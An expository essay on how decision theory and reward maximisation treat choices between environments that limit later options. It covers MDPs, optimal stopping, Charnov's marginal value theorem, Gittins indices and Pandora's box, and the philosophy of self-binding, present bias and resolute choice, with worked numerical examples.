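# Choosing which environment to remain in when it limits later options: decision theory and reward maximisation

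## The question, and the concepts needed to state it

In decision theory, an environment can be understood as a part of the world that an agent can stay in or leave, with its own states, transitions between states and available actions. Choosing which environment to stay in also determines what the agent will be able to do afterwards. People make such choices when they sign a contract without an exit clause, take a path that they can leave only by going down, or agree today on a restaurant for next week. Decision theorists have studied these choices since the 1950s and disagree about whether they need special treatment. Perhaps they are ordinary choices with delayed consequences, which an agent handles correctly by maximising a sum of rewards. Or the range of later options may matter in a way that no reward for outcomes can express.

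A small example shows the disagreement. An agent must settle in one of two environments, Wide or Narrow, and cannot move afterwards. In Wide it will later choose between x, which is worth 10 to it, and y, which is worth 6. In Narrow it will later find only x. Entry to either is free, and the wait is equally long. A menu is a set of options from which an agent will choose later, so the agent is choosing today between the menus {x, y} and {x}. Entering Narrow is also a one-way move, a step that permanently removes some earlier option, in this case y. Does the agent have any reason to prefer one environment to the other?

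### Markov decision processes

The usual formal model for choices that unfold over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Sutton and Barto (2018) set it out in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook on agents that learn from reward. At each time step, the agent is in some state s and picks an available action a. It then receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on how the modeller describes states rather than a claim about the world. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. If an agent gave up its right to leave last year, its current state must include the loss of that right.

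A history is the sequence of observations and actions so far, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state or after each history. The textbook's policies depend only on the state. In a finite MDP, some policy of this kind always does at least as well as any other policy, including those that use the history.

The agent cares about rewards over the whole future, and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the later ones count. It multiplies value once for every step of delay, so the agent maximises the expected value of

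R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has the finite value 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The discount factor alone can determine which choice is best. In one of the textbook's exercises, an agent repeatedly chooses between two loops. The left loop gives a reward of 1 immediately and 0 on the way back, while the right loop gives 0 immediately and 2 on the way back. Each round, the left loop is worth 1 and the right loop is worth 2γ, so the agent should go left if γ is below one half and right if it is above.

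The optimal value of a state, V(s), is the expected discounted sum of rewards from s if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. A state's value depends heavily on how the agent acts afterwards. Sutton and Barto describe a grid of 25 squares in which one special square gives a reward of 10 and then sends the agent to a square near the edge, where bumping into the border brings a penalty of 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the special square has a value of only 8.8 for an agent that moves at random, less than the immediate reward of 10, because the agent is likely to bump into the border afterwards. The same square has a value of 24.4 for an agent that moves optimally.

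Optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, the maximum runs over the actions available in s, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. For each action, the equation adds the immediate reward to the discounted average value of the states the action may lead to. The value of s is the largest of these totals. The values of the next states depend in the same way on the states that follow them. For a finite MDP with γ below 1, exactly one set of values satisfies the equation in every state at once. An agent that has these values needs to look only one step ahead, because V(s′) already accounts for the best use of everything it will be able to do from s′ onwards.

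### Making the environment the first action

Nothing in the model restricts actions to small movements. Sutton and Barto mention the voltages in a robot's arm as possible actions, and also the decision whether to go to graduate school. Nor do the steps have to last equally long. A modeller can therefore place one extra state in front of Wide and Narrow, with two actions, "enter Wide" and "enter Narrow", each with an immediate reward of 0. After x or y the process ends. The Bellman equation then gives, working backwards,

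V(Wide) = max(10, 6) = 10

V(Narrow) = max(10) = 10

and with γ = 0.9 each of the two first actions is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

The construction is general. It combines the MDPs for several environments into one by keeping their states separate and connecting them all to a common starting state. The combined MDP includes an action for leaving an environment only where the agent can leave. Choosing an environment is then a single choice within a larger decision problem, and the agent compares environments by the optimal value of the states through which it enters them. This assumes that the same reward scale and discount factor apply to all the environments, which is easy to accept for x and y but harder for, say, two careers.

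There is also a practical limit, because the larger MDP has to contain every later choice in every environment, with its probabilities. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose 1954 axioms underlie much of modern decision theory, saw this difficulty in his own approach, which he summed up in the proverb "Look before you leap". He conceded that nobody can plan even a picnic or play a game of chess in this way, in a passage reproduced in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020). Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) takes this as a restriction to "small worlds", in which an agent can examine in advance every situation it might face. The textbook's figures for games illustrate the difficulty. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and solving its Bellman equation exactly would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the time. So the reduction to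 one large problem may be possible in principle even for an agent that could never carry it out. The limit does not affect Wide and Narrow, which have two options between them.

### What an extra option adds

Adding a new action, b, in one state, t, of any MDP never lowers the optimal value of any state, as long as the rewards, the discount factor and the transition probabilities of the old actions stay the same. The agent can still follow every policy it could follow before by never choosing b, and each of those policies earns what it earned before. Optimal value is the best value that any policy achieves, so adding new policies to the old ones cannot lower it.

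Now suppose that b is no improvement on what the agent could already do in t, that is,

r(t, b) + γ Σ p(s′ | t, b) V(s′) ≤ V(t),

where V stands for the optimal values before the addition. Adding b then leaves the maximum in the Bellman equation at t where it was. The old values still satisfy the equation in every state, and because the equation has only one solution they are the new values too. An option that the agent will not take adds nothing, either in the state where it becomes available or in any earlier state from which the agent might have headed there. In Wide the extra option is y, and since 6 is less than 10 its presence changes nothing.

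Sutton and Barto use this freedom in their example of a can-collecting robot, which has the action "recharge" when its battery is low but not when it is high. They reason that recharging a full battery would always be foolish. They can leave the action out of the high-battery state because no optimal policy would use it there.

"Will not take" has to mean "will not take in any circumstances". Suppose there is a one in five chance that x will have sold out by the time the agent chooses. Wide is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, because the agent can fall back on y, while Narrow is worth only 0.8 × 10 = 8. A fire exit is valuable for the same reason, even if nobody ever has to use it. An agent that picks from its menu at random, however, gets 8 on average in Wide and 10 in Narrow, so the guarantee that options never hurt applies to optimal value, not to the value of the policy an agent actually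 follows.

In the example as it stands, x is certain to be available and the agent chooses well, so it is indifferent between Wide and Narrow and would not give up any reward to keep y available. Economists usually reach the same conclusion without using MDPs. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2023) explain in *Freedom Counts* that standard practice in economics is to rank menus by their best item, a rule known as indirect utility. Their example has the same form as Wide and Narrow, comparing a menu with an apple and an orange to a menu with only the apple.

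### Four reasons not to be indifferent

Many people would still hesitate to call the two environments equal, for any of four reasons: the agent's tastes may change, it may learn something before it chooses, other agents may react to what it can do, or it may value having the choice.

Changes of taste can favour either environment. If there is a one in four chance that the agent will by then value y at 10 and x at 6, Wide is still worth 10 but Narrow falls to 9. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, showed that a person who sometimes strictly prefers the union of two menus to each menu alone can be choosing as if uncertain about future tastes. But the agent may instead foresee a change that it now disapproves of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes people who prefer a large later reward to a small earlier one until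 the small one is close, then reverse their preference. If y is a temptation of that sort, the agent in Wide will end up with y, which it now values at 6, so it does better to enter Narrow. Using the maximum in the Bellman equation assumes that whoever chooses later will rank the options as the agent does today.

Learning can make Wide worth more than Narrow. Suppose that x is worth 10 only on average, and will turn out to be worth either 20 or 0 with equal probability. If the agent finds out which before it chooses between x and y, it takes x when x is worth 20 and y when x is worth 0, so Wide is worth ½ × 20 + ½ × 6 = 13, against 10 for Narrow. The difference of 3 is option value, which is what an agent gains by keeping a choice open until it knows more. If the agent finds out only after choosing, the difference disappears. The standard model can represent this, because the modeller can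 add states for what the agent may find out, and the agent then takes y half the time. The modeller can treat an uncertain change of taste in the same way, provided that the agent is content today to let its later taste decide.

An extra option can also leave an agent worse off if other people respond to its presence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, based on an idea of the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer work on him and the robber's only sensible course is to flee before the police arrive. The man is safer because he has lost the ability to respond sensibly to a threat. Likewise, if a rival seizes x from anyone who could fall back on y, but not from anyone who has only x, Wide yields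 6 and Narrow yields 10. The proof that extra options never hurt is still valid, but it does not apply here because adding y changes what happens when the agent tries to take x.

The last reason is that an agent may simply value having a choice, even when it already knows what it will choose. This reason does not depend on uncertainty, temptation or a rival. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed axioms for comparing menus by the freedom they offer. Both this motive and uncertainty about future preferences can lead someone not to rank menus by their best item, and *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* separates the two. Ferreira and colleagues looked for the motive by asking 4,902 people in ten countries to compare menus of hospitals. They counted respondents as valuing freedom for its own sake if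 they judged a menu better overall because it offered more freedom, although its best item was no better than the other menu's. More than 80 per cent did so at least once, but each person made 15 comparisons, so the share of relevant cases in which it happened, 48 per cent, is more informative. Respondents were also only answering a questionnaire and did not have to give anything up.

### Two questions

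A defender of reward maximisation can reply that giving the agent a small reward for entering Wide makes the model rank Wide first. This always works with two alternatives, but it is much less obvious that a single reward and a single discount factor can match everything an agent prefers, across all the environments it might enter and all the ways it might act in them. The reduction to reward maximisation is the claim that some reward and discount exist whose expected sum ranks the agent's alternatives exactly as the agent does. It is close to what computer scientists call the reward hypothesis. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out to specify the hidden conditions of that hypothesis in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Pitis (2019) observed in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that nobody had established that the MDP suits general use, as opposed to particular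 tasks such as games. One question is therefore whether a suitable reward always exists, and the answer may depend on whether the reward can draw on the whole history or only on the latest step.

The other question is what we learn by starting from the limits on options instead. A bonus for entering Wide represents the agent's preference for Wide, but the bonus is the same whether the agent expects its tastes to change or enjoys having a choice. These two agents' preferences will differ once someone replaces y with another option. Theorists of menus, self-binding and strategic commitment study how an agent ranks the restrictions themselves, and try to infer from these rankings what the agent expects of its later self and of other people.

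## Staying or leaving as a problem within one decision process, from the 1950s

Reward maximisation has worked well on problems about when to stay and when to leave. Mathematicians have proved exact rules for several classes of these problems, and some of the rules are simple enough to apply by hand. Most of this work builds on dynamic programming, a method Bellman developed in the 1950s that works backwards from the values of later states.

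### Optimal stopping

In an optimal stopping problem, an agent decides at each step whether to carry on or to end the process and collect a payment. Suppose that a walker is on a ridge that she can leave only downwards, into a valley. In fair weather an hour on the ridge is worth 6 to her. Each hour there is a one in five chance that the weather turns bad for the rest of the trip, and then the ridge is worth nothing. The valley is worth 50 to her in total, whenever she gets there, and she cannot climb back up. Her discount factor is 0.9 per hour. Descending is a one-way move, and the Bellman equation for her problem is

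V(s) = max{ 50, r(s) + γ Σ p(s′ | s) V(s′) }

The first term is the value after moving, and the second is the value of staying for at least another hour. In bad weather, descending at once gives 50 and waiting an hour gives 0.9 × 50 = 45, so she descends. In fair weather, staying until the weather turns gives V = 6 + 0.9 × (0.8V + 0.2 × 50), or about 53.6. This is more than 50, so she stays.

The calculation needs no separate penalty for the irreversible descent, because the ridge's value already includes the option to go down later and the valley's value includes no option to come back up. Most of the ridge's value comes from the option to descend. If the walker could never descend, the ridge would be worth only 6/(1 − 0.72), or about 21.4. Delaying the valley by an hour reduces its value to her by a tenth of 50, or 5, so she should stay as long as an hour on the ridge is worth more than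 that.

### The marginal value theorem

For an animal that feeds in one patch after another, the value of leaving a patch depends on how well it will do in later ones, which depends in turn on when it leaves those. The ecologist Eric Charnov solved this problem in 1976 with the marginal value theorem. In his model, a forager depletes each patch as it feeds, so its intake rate falls, and it has to travel to reach a fresh patch. To maximise its long-run average intake rate, counting travel time, it should leave when its intake rate in the current patch falls to the highest long-run average it can achieve in the habitat.

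To derive this, let G(t) be the total food that the forager has gathered after t minutes in a patch, and let T be the travelling time. If it leaves every patch after t minutes, its average intake is

R(t) = G(t) / (t + T)

and differentiating gives

R′(t) = [ G′(t) − R(t) ] / (t + T)

where G′(t) is the current yield. The average therefore rises with t while the current yield is above it and falls once the yield is below it. Since the yield only declines, the two cross once, and the average is highest where they cross.

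Suppose a patch yields 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units of food in successive minutes, and the next patch is 5 minutes away.

| Leave after minute | Yield of that minute | Total food | Minutes including travel | Average per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 7 | 2.57 |
| 3 | 6 | 24 | 8 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 28 | 9 | 3.11 |
| 5 | 2 | 30 | 10 | 3.00 |

The fourth minute yields 4, which raises the average from 3.00 to 3.11 per minute. The fifth yields only 2 and would lower it, so the forager should leave after minute 4, even though food remains. If the next patch were only 2 minutes away, it should leave after minute 3, and if it were 12 minutes away, it should stay for all five. The same threshold applies to patches of different quality. A forager that finds a rare poor patch with a first-minute yield of 3 should skip it, because it averages 3.11 per minute elsewhere.

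The theorem becomes a stopping problem like the walker's if we subtract an amount λ from the forager's gain for every minute it spends feeding or travelling. A visit of t minutes then has a net gain of G(t) − λ(t + T). When λ = 28/9, or about 3.11, the net gain is zero for a four-minute visit and negative for a visit of any other length. The best long-run average is therefore the λ at which the best visit has a net gain of zero, and the forager stays for another minute only if it would gain more than λ in that minute.

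Charnov's forager maximises an average rather than a discounted sum, but a discounted version gives similar results. With γ = 0.9, arriving at a fresh patch is worth 40.8 to a forager that always leaves after minute 4, and 40.4 to one that stays for minute 5. With γ = 0.8 the figures are 25.7 and 25.9, so a more impatient forager stays for minute 5 to take the last 2 units.

Nolting, Hinkelman and Brassil, in *A Spatially Explicit Analogue of Charnov's Marginal Value Theorem*, object that the theorem does not explicitly represent how resources are distributed in space. The book *Foraging Theory* (1986) presents the basic rate-maximising models and extends them to foragers with incomplete information and to trade-offs between food and the danger of being eaten. A modeller can include location, information and danger in the states and rewards of an MDP, so their absence from the basic model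 is not an objection to the reduction. Researchers have since compared the theorem's predictions with the behaviour of animals and people.

### The Gittins index

Charnov's forager moves on to a fresh patch, so it never has to decide whether to return to an old one. In the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a slot machine with several levers, the agent can return to any of several processes. At each step it chooses one, receives a reward from it and sees it move to a new state, while the others stay as they were.

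The Bellman equation also solves this problem in principle, but the joint states multiply, so ten processes with ten states each have 10¹⁰ joint states. Bellman solved a special case with two processes, one with a known success rate and one with an unknown rate (Niño-Mora, 2023, *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*). The general problem was reputed to be hopeless. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, repeat a story about a well-known researcher who was told that someone had solved it and replied that it was not the kind of problem that could have a solution. John Gittins and David Jones published a solution in 1974.

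Their solution considers each process separately and compares it with a retirement payment, a lump sum M that the agent could collect at any step by quitting for good. For a process in state x, the optimal value with this payment on offer is

φ(x, M) = max{ M, r(x) + γ Σ p(x′ | x) φ(x′, M) }

The agent should quit at once if M is very large and carry on if M is very small. The Gittins index of the process is the payment at which the agent is indifferent between quitting and carrying on. The walker's ridge has an index of 60 in fair weather, because an hour on the ridge followed by a payment of 60 is worth 6 + 0.9 × 60 = 60. In bad weather its index is 0. Gittins and Jones proved that an agent maximises its expected discounted reward by always choosing the process with the highest current index. For ten processes with ten states each, the agent needs 100 indices instead of a value for each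 of the 10¹⁰ combinations of states. In 1979 Gittins gave a unified account of these indices and applied them to scheduling, clinical trials and search.

The option with the highest index is not always the one that looks best one step ahead. Scully and Terenin show this with Pandora's box, a search problem that the economist Martin Weitzman studied in 1979. An agent can open boxes at a cost and keep the prize from one open box at the end. In their example, the agent does not discount later rewards and has already opened a box containing 10. Opening either of two other boxes costs 1. Box 1 contains 14 or 0 with equal probability, and box 2 contains 18 with probability one fifth and otherwise 0.

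An agent that could open only one more box should open box 1. It would then expect ½ × 14 + ½ × 10 − 1 = 11, compared with 10.6 for box 2. But it can open the other box if the first one disappoints, and this reverses the order. Starting with box 1 is worth 11.3 and starting with box 2 is worth 11.4. The indices give the right answer directly. The index G of a closed box is the prize in hand at which opening the box just stops being worthwhile:

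E[ max(v − G, 0) ] = c

where v is the unknown prize and c the cost of opening. For box 1, ½ × (14 − G) = 1 gives G = 12, and for box 2, ⅕ × (18 − G) = 1 gives G = 13. The index of an open box is simply its prize. The agent should therefore open box 2, then box 1 if it finds nothing, and then fall back on the 10 if box 1 is empty as well.

The definition of G also helps explain why the rule is optimal. The cost of opening a box equals, on average, the amount by which its prize exceeds G. If opening were free but the agent could never receive more than G from a box, it would open every box and take the largest capped prize. That prize would be 13 with probability one fifth, and otherwise 12 or 10 with equal probability, for an average of 11.4. No policy in the real problem can do better than this, because an agent that finds a prize above G and leaves it behind has paid the opening cost without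 receiving the excess. The index rule reaches this bound because it always opens the closed box with the highest index. If the prize is above that index, it is also above the index of every box that is still closed, so the agent stops and takes it.

*The Staged Pandora's Box* (Vu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) extends this calculation to candidates whose value the agent learns in stages, such as a training run that a researcher can pause and resume. If the candidates are independent, the optimal value is still the expected value of the largest capped prize, or of the result already in hand if that is larger. The index still works when the agent can leave a half-inspected candidate and return to it later.

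### Environments with choices inside them

In each of these processes, the agent can only continue or leave, but most environments offer several actions. A bandit superprocess is a collection of independent MDPs, and the agent can act in only one of them at a time. *Combinatorial Markov Search* (2025) cites work by Nash from 1973 for the idea.

With Wide and Narrow, the agent entered one environment for good, so it could solve each one separately and compare the results. If it can move back and forth, this may no longer work, because the best action inside one environment can depend on what is waiting in the others. In 1980 the mathematician Peter Whittle identified a condition under which the problem does not arise. Give the agent a retirement payment M as before, and let it choose among actions as well:

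φ(x, M) = max{ M, max over a of [ r(x, a) + γ Σ p(x′ | x, a) φ(x′, M) ] }

The index of the environment in state x is again the smallest M at which quitting is optimal. Whittle's condition requires every state to have a single action that is the best way to continue for every M from 0 up to the index, unless quitting is already optimal at M = 0. If every environment meets this condition, the agent can fix one action for each state, which reduces the problem to an ordinary bandit problem. Working in the environment with the highest index is then optimal.

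Pandora's box no longer satisfies the condition if the agent can also take box 1 without opening it, which is worth 7 on average and saves the opening cost. With a retirement payment M between 0 and 14, opening the box is worth ½ × 14 + ½ × M − 1 = 6 + M/2. Taking it unopened is better if M is below 2 and opening it is better if M is above 2, so neither action is best for every M. The index of the box is still 12, because at M = 12 the agent is indifferent between quitting and opening the box. If the alternative is a sure prize of 1, the index rule selects the box, because 12 is more than 1, and uses the action that is best at M = 12, which is to open it. This gives 6 + ½ = 6.5, whereas taking the box unopened gives 7. If the sure prize is 10, opening the box is best and gives 11, so the best action within the box depends on what else is available.

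Such violations are common. Scully and Terenin report that a box that the agent may take unopened satisfies the condition only if opening it costs too much to ever be worthwhile. They also cite a proof that this version of the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Glazebrook showed in 1982 that Whittle's condition is, in a precise sense, necessary as well as sufficient for an index rule to be optimal.

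A violation does not necessarily lose much value, though. In *Optimal Sequential Exploration*, Brown and Smith (2013) studied where to drill for oil and gas in part of the North Sea, with 25 possible wells and about 10¹⁵ states. They grouped the wells into clusters and, for one part of the analysis, treated the clusters as independent MDPs. In one cluster of six wells, the best place to start depended on the retirement payment. For low payments, it was a well that was fairly cheap to drill and provided a lot of information about its neighbours, even though it would lose money on average if drilled alone. For payments between 43 and 66 billion dollars, it was the well with the highest expected value. Information about other wells is of little use to a driller who is about to quit, or to one who will work elsewhere for a long time before returning.

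To measure what was at stake, Brown and Smith used a step in Whittle's proof that gives an upper bound on the value of any policy:

B − ∫ φ₁′(m) φ₂′(m) … φₙ′(m) dm, with m running from 0 to B

Here φᵢ′(m) is the rate at which the value of cluster i rises with the retirement payment, and B is a payment large enough to make the agent quit at once. The bound is exact if Whittle's condition holds. For the original three boxes, it gives 13 − (2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.8) = 11.4. In the North Sea case it was 17,294 million dollars. Fixing one drilling policy inside each cluster and using the index rule only to choose between clusters was worth 17,261 million. Ignoring the interaction therefore reduced the value by at most 0.19 per cent in this model, compared with 7 per cent for the box beside a sure prize of 1.

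In *Multitasking*, Hadfield-Menell and Russell (2015) conclude from superprocesses that many practical applications of sequential decision analysis are technically incorrect. An analyst who solves a decision problem in isolation is usually solving one part of a larger problem, and the best action for that part may be wrong for the whole. The combined MDP still has an optimal policy, so the reduction still holds, but an agent that can come and go between environments may be unable to find that policy by scoring each environment separately.

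### What the solutions assume

All these rules require the agent to know the dynamics. The agent knows the probabilities of what a closed box may contain, though not the actual contents. Bellman's problem with an unknown success rate also meets this requirement, because the agent starts with a probability distribution over the rate and its current beliefs become part of the state. The theorems do not cover an agent that has no such distribution and so has to learn by trial.

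The index rule also requires the processes to be independent, but in the North Sea a dry well makes success less likely at neighbouring sites, including those in other clusters. Vu and colleagues prove that when observing one candidate gives information about another, two problems can have different best first moves even if each candidate, considered alone, is the same in both.

The index rule also requires that unattended processes do not change. Whittle dropped this assumption in the late 1980s in his model of restless bandits, where a process can change while the agent is busy elsewhere. He replaced the retirement payment with a subsidy for leaving a process alone. The resulting index is a useful rule of thumb but is not optimal in general. Niño-Mora reports a proof by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that the restless problem is PSPACE-hard even if every process moves in a completely predictable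 way. PSPACE-hardness is stronger evidence of intractability than NP-hardness. Other assumptions are easier to relax. El Karoui and Karatzas (1993), in *General Gittins index processes in discrete time*, proved that the index rule remains optimal for processes without the Markov property, whose next step can depend on the whole past. Eliaz, Fershtman and Frug, in *On the Optimal Scheduling of Attention*, found an optimal index rule for when unattended tasks continue to affect the agent's payoff, provided the payoff is the sum or the product of the tasks' outputs.

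The index rule also requires that the agent can keep what it has while it searches, as it keeps the prize of 10 in the three-box problem. Suppose instead that opening another box forfeits whatever the agent already has, as when an employee has to resign before trying a new job. Opening box 2, and then box 1 if box 2 is empty, is now worth only ⅕ × 18 + ⅘ × 6 − 1 = 7.4, and the opposite order is worth 7.3. The agent should therefore keep its 10 and open neither box, although their indices are still 12 and 13, both above 10.

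The reduction itself still holds, since a modeller can put forfeited prizes, drifting processes and correlated wells into the state of one larger MDP. A change in what the agent wants is harder to accommodate. Suppose a forager discounts at 0.9 when it reaches a patch and plans to leave after minute 4. If its discount factor has dropped to 0.8 by the end of that minute, it will stay for the fifth. Doing this in every patch lowers the value of a fresh patch from 40.8 to 40.4, measured with the original discount factor. No single discount factor produces both the plan to leave and the choice to stay. If the forager could foresee the change, it would have a reason to give up some reward for something that forced it to leave on time.

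## Binding one's later self, from 1955

The forager abandoned its plan because its discount factor fell, but a person can abandon a plan even when nothing unexpected has happened. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1955) imagined someone who spreads a fixed stock of goods over time and knows exactly what they will want and what they will have. He concluded that this person, if free to reconsider, would generally not carry out the plan that looked best at the start. Their choices lack dynamic consistency, the property that a plan preferred now is still preferred when the time comes to carry it out.

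### When discounting reverses a preference

Strotz distinguished between weighting a future pleasure by its date and weighting it by its distance from the present. The date matters, for example, when someone looks forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday. A weight that depends only on the date stays the same as the date approaches, so it never upsets a plan, whereas a weight that depends on distance changes every day.

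Let D(k) be the weight of a payoff k steps away, with D(0) = 1, and let an agent choose between a payoff a at time 1 and a payoff b at time 2. At time 0 it compares D(1)a with D(2)b. At time 1 it compares a with D(1)b. These comparisons agree for every a and b only if

D(2)/D(1) = D(1)/D(0)

The same argument for later dates shows that D(k + 1)/D(k) must equal a constant γ for every k. This is exponential discounting, the kind that a Markov decision process uses. If any two of these ratios differ, the agent will rank some pair of payoffs one way in advance and the other way later.

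Present bias is a simple departure from the exponential pattern. Suppose an agent gives full weight to what it gets now and half weight to everything later, no matter how much later. It can have a reward of 6 at time 1 or 10 at time 2.

| | 6 at time 1 | 10 at time 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judged at time 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Judged at time 1 | 6 | 5 |

At time 0 the agent wants to wait for the 10, but at time 1 it takes the 6. The same reversal happens whenever the later payoff is larger than the earlier one but less than twice as large.

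If the agent foresees this, it expects at time 0 to end up with the 6, which counts for only 3. Without the 6, it would end up with the 10, which counts for 5. It would therefore give up as much as 2 at time 0 to have the earlier payoff removed. Removing it is a commitment, a present act that takes away a later option or makes it less attractive. A penalty of slightly more than 1 for taking the 6 would work just as well, and the agent would never incur it. The commitment has to be firm because at time 1 the agent would give up as much as 1 to get the 6 back. Strotz's paper opens with lines from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

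An exponential discounter would never give up reward to remove the 6. It compares 6γ with 10γ² at time 0 and 6 with 10γ at time 1, so at both times it prefers the 10 if γ is above 0.6 and the 6 if γ is below 0.6. Removing the 6 makes no difference to an agent that would have waited and harms one that would not. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues in *Dangers of Willpower* that a consistent maximiser therefore has no reason to buy disulfiram, a drug that makes people ill if they drink alcohol. Conventional utility theory can explain why somebody starts using a substance, and why an experienced user might prefer to carry on, but not why an addict would try to restrict their own later choices.

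Strotz thought that people did this all the time. He mentioned savings clubs with poor returns, and his own decision to take his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine although he could have used the interest. He was puzzled that people did not commit themselves more often, and thought uncertainty was the reason. The example supports this explanation. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the 10 will fall through, and that the agent will find out at time 1. With the 6 removed, its prospects at time 0 are worth 0.8 × 5 = 4, so removing the 6 is worth only 1 to it instead of 2. If the chance is two in five, removing the 6 is worth nothing. A commitment that lapsed if the 10 fell through would be worth more, but somebody would have to foresee that possibility and include it in the terms.

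### Three ways through one decision tree

Strotz's agent changes its mind merely because time passes. The economist Peter Hammond extended the analysis in 1976 to changes of taste from any cause, including the agent's own earlier choices. His best-known example is a potential addict. She first decides whether to try a drug and, if she tries it, later decides whether to stop or to continue. At the start she would most like to try it and stop, but trying it will change her preferences. Some invented values make the problem definite:

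| Outcome | Value to her at the start | Value to her after trying |
|---|---|---|
| Never try the drug | 6 | 4 |
| Try it, then stop | 10 | 6 |
| Try it and continue | 0 | 10 |

A naive agent ignores the coming change. She tries the drug, intending to stop, but continues and gets the outcome she originally valued at 0. Strotz called people who plan like this spendthrifts.

A sophisticated agent predicts what she will do later and plans around it. She sees that trying the drug will lead to addiction, so the only outcomes open to her are abstaining, worth 6, and addiction, worth 0, and she never tries it. Strotz called this consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow.

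A resolute agent adopts the plan of trying the drug and stopping, and keeps to it. She gets the outcome worth 10.

Foresight does not always make people more patient. Suppose the present-biased agent can also take 4 at time 0. A naive agent turns it down because it expects to wait for the 10, which counts for 5, but it later takes the 6 instead. A sophisticated agent knows that it would end up with the 6, which counts for 3, so it takes the 4 immediately.

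Hammond also found that naive and sophisticated choices are likely to be "incoherent", in the sense that no preference relation corresponds to them, a result stated in his abstract in the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*. The potential addict illustrates this. A sophisticated agent would try the drug and stop if she could not continue after trying it, but she abstains if she can continue. The option to continue therefore changes her choice even though she never takes it. A naive agent chooses addiction when all three outcomes are possible, but rejects it if the only alternative is never to try the drug. No fixed ranking of the three outcomes produces either pattern. By contrast, an agent that maximises one reward does not change its choice when the outcome it ranks last becomes unavailable.

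The sophisticated agent could do better with a commitment. At the start she would give up as much as 4 for something that made continuing impossible, because she could then safely try the drug. Odysseus is in the same position. He could avoid the Sirens, but he wants to hear them sing, and the ropes let him do so without steering towards them. The philosopher Jon Elster made him the emblem of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). *Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek, 2007) reports Elster's definition that agents commit themselves when they act to remove some of the alternatives they would otherwise have later. Elster also discussed leaving money with a friend who may keep it if one gives in, and using hypnosis or drugs to make oneself unresponsive to the temptation.

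Verbeek finds the definition too narrow. His Ulysses is an office worker in Troy who must pass a bar called the Sirens on his way home to dinner. If he goes to an evening lecture to avoid the bar, he gains options as well as losing one, yet he has surely committed himself. The same is true of most choices between environments. Someone who moves to a remote village to avoid a casino also gets neighbours, a garden and a longer journey to work, so their later options are different, not just fewer.

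### Keeping to a plan that one no longer prefers

An agent who chooses resolutely gives up less than one who abstains or pays for ropes. The obvious objection is that after trying the drug, she prefers to continue, so stopping means acting against her preference at that moment. Elster thought that nobody could do this, because he took preferring x to y to mean choosing x when offered both. Verbeek replies that a preference is a comparative judgement of value, which someone can hold without acting on it. This makes resolute choice possible, but whether it is rational is more controversial.

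Edward McClennen defended resolute choice by comparing the agent's situation at different times. Trying the drug and then stopping is worth more to the potential addict than never trying it, both at the start (10 against 6) and later (6 against 4). A sophisticated agent, who never tries the drug, is therefore worse off by her own standards at both times. David Gauthier reached a similar conclusion by evaluating ways of deliberating instead of single acts. He proposed that an agent should carry out a resolution if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never made it. After trying the drug, the agent values stopping at 6 and never having tried it at 4. Without the resolution she would never have tried it, so she should stop.

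Neither McClennen's defence nor Gauthier's helps the present-biased agent from the original problem. Without a resolution, it would take the 6 at time 1, because waiting is then worth only 5 to it. Its later self would therefore lose by keeping a resolution to wait, so the agent fails both tests. The two arguments succeed when a sophisticated agent would otherwise have avoided the temptation altogether, but not when it would have given in.

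The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, argues that the defences fail even in cases like the potential addict's. Her example is someone who plans to watch a single television episode in a coffee break. If rationality means doing well by one's preferences, the standard changes when the preferences change. At the start, the best way of deliberating leads the viewer to stop after one episode, but once she has watched it, the best way lets her watch another. Gauthier had noted that tempted people often still want to resist similar temptations in future, and thought this gave them a reason to resist now. Thoma answers that they would do even better by giving in just this once and resisting later.

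The present-biased agent illustrates her point. Suppose it faces the same choice twice. At time 1 of the first round, it values waiting both times at 5 + 5 = 10 and giving in both times at 6 + 3 = 9, so it prefers always waiting to always giving in. But it values giving in now and waiting next time at 6 + 5 = 11, more than either. Gauthier's argument works only if the agent treats similar occasions alike, and the agent's preferences don't require that.

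McClennen's argument can also be read as a case for cooperation between the earlier and the later self. Thoma objects that if the two selves are separate agents, the later one never agreed to the arrangement. She is in the position of a farmer who comes back from a break to find that a neighbour has harvested half his field unasked, and who does not have to return the favour. If the two selves are one agent, she has changed her mind, and a promise to somebody who no longer wants it kept has little force.

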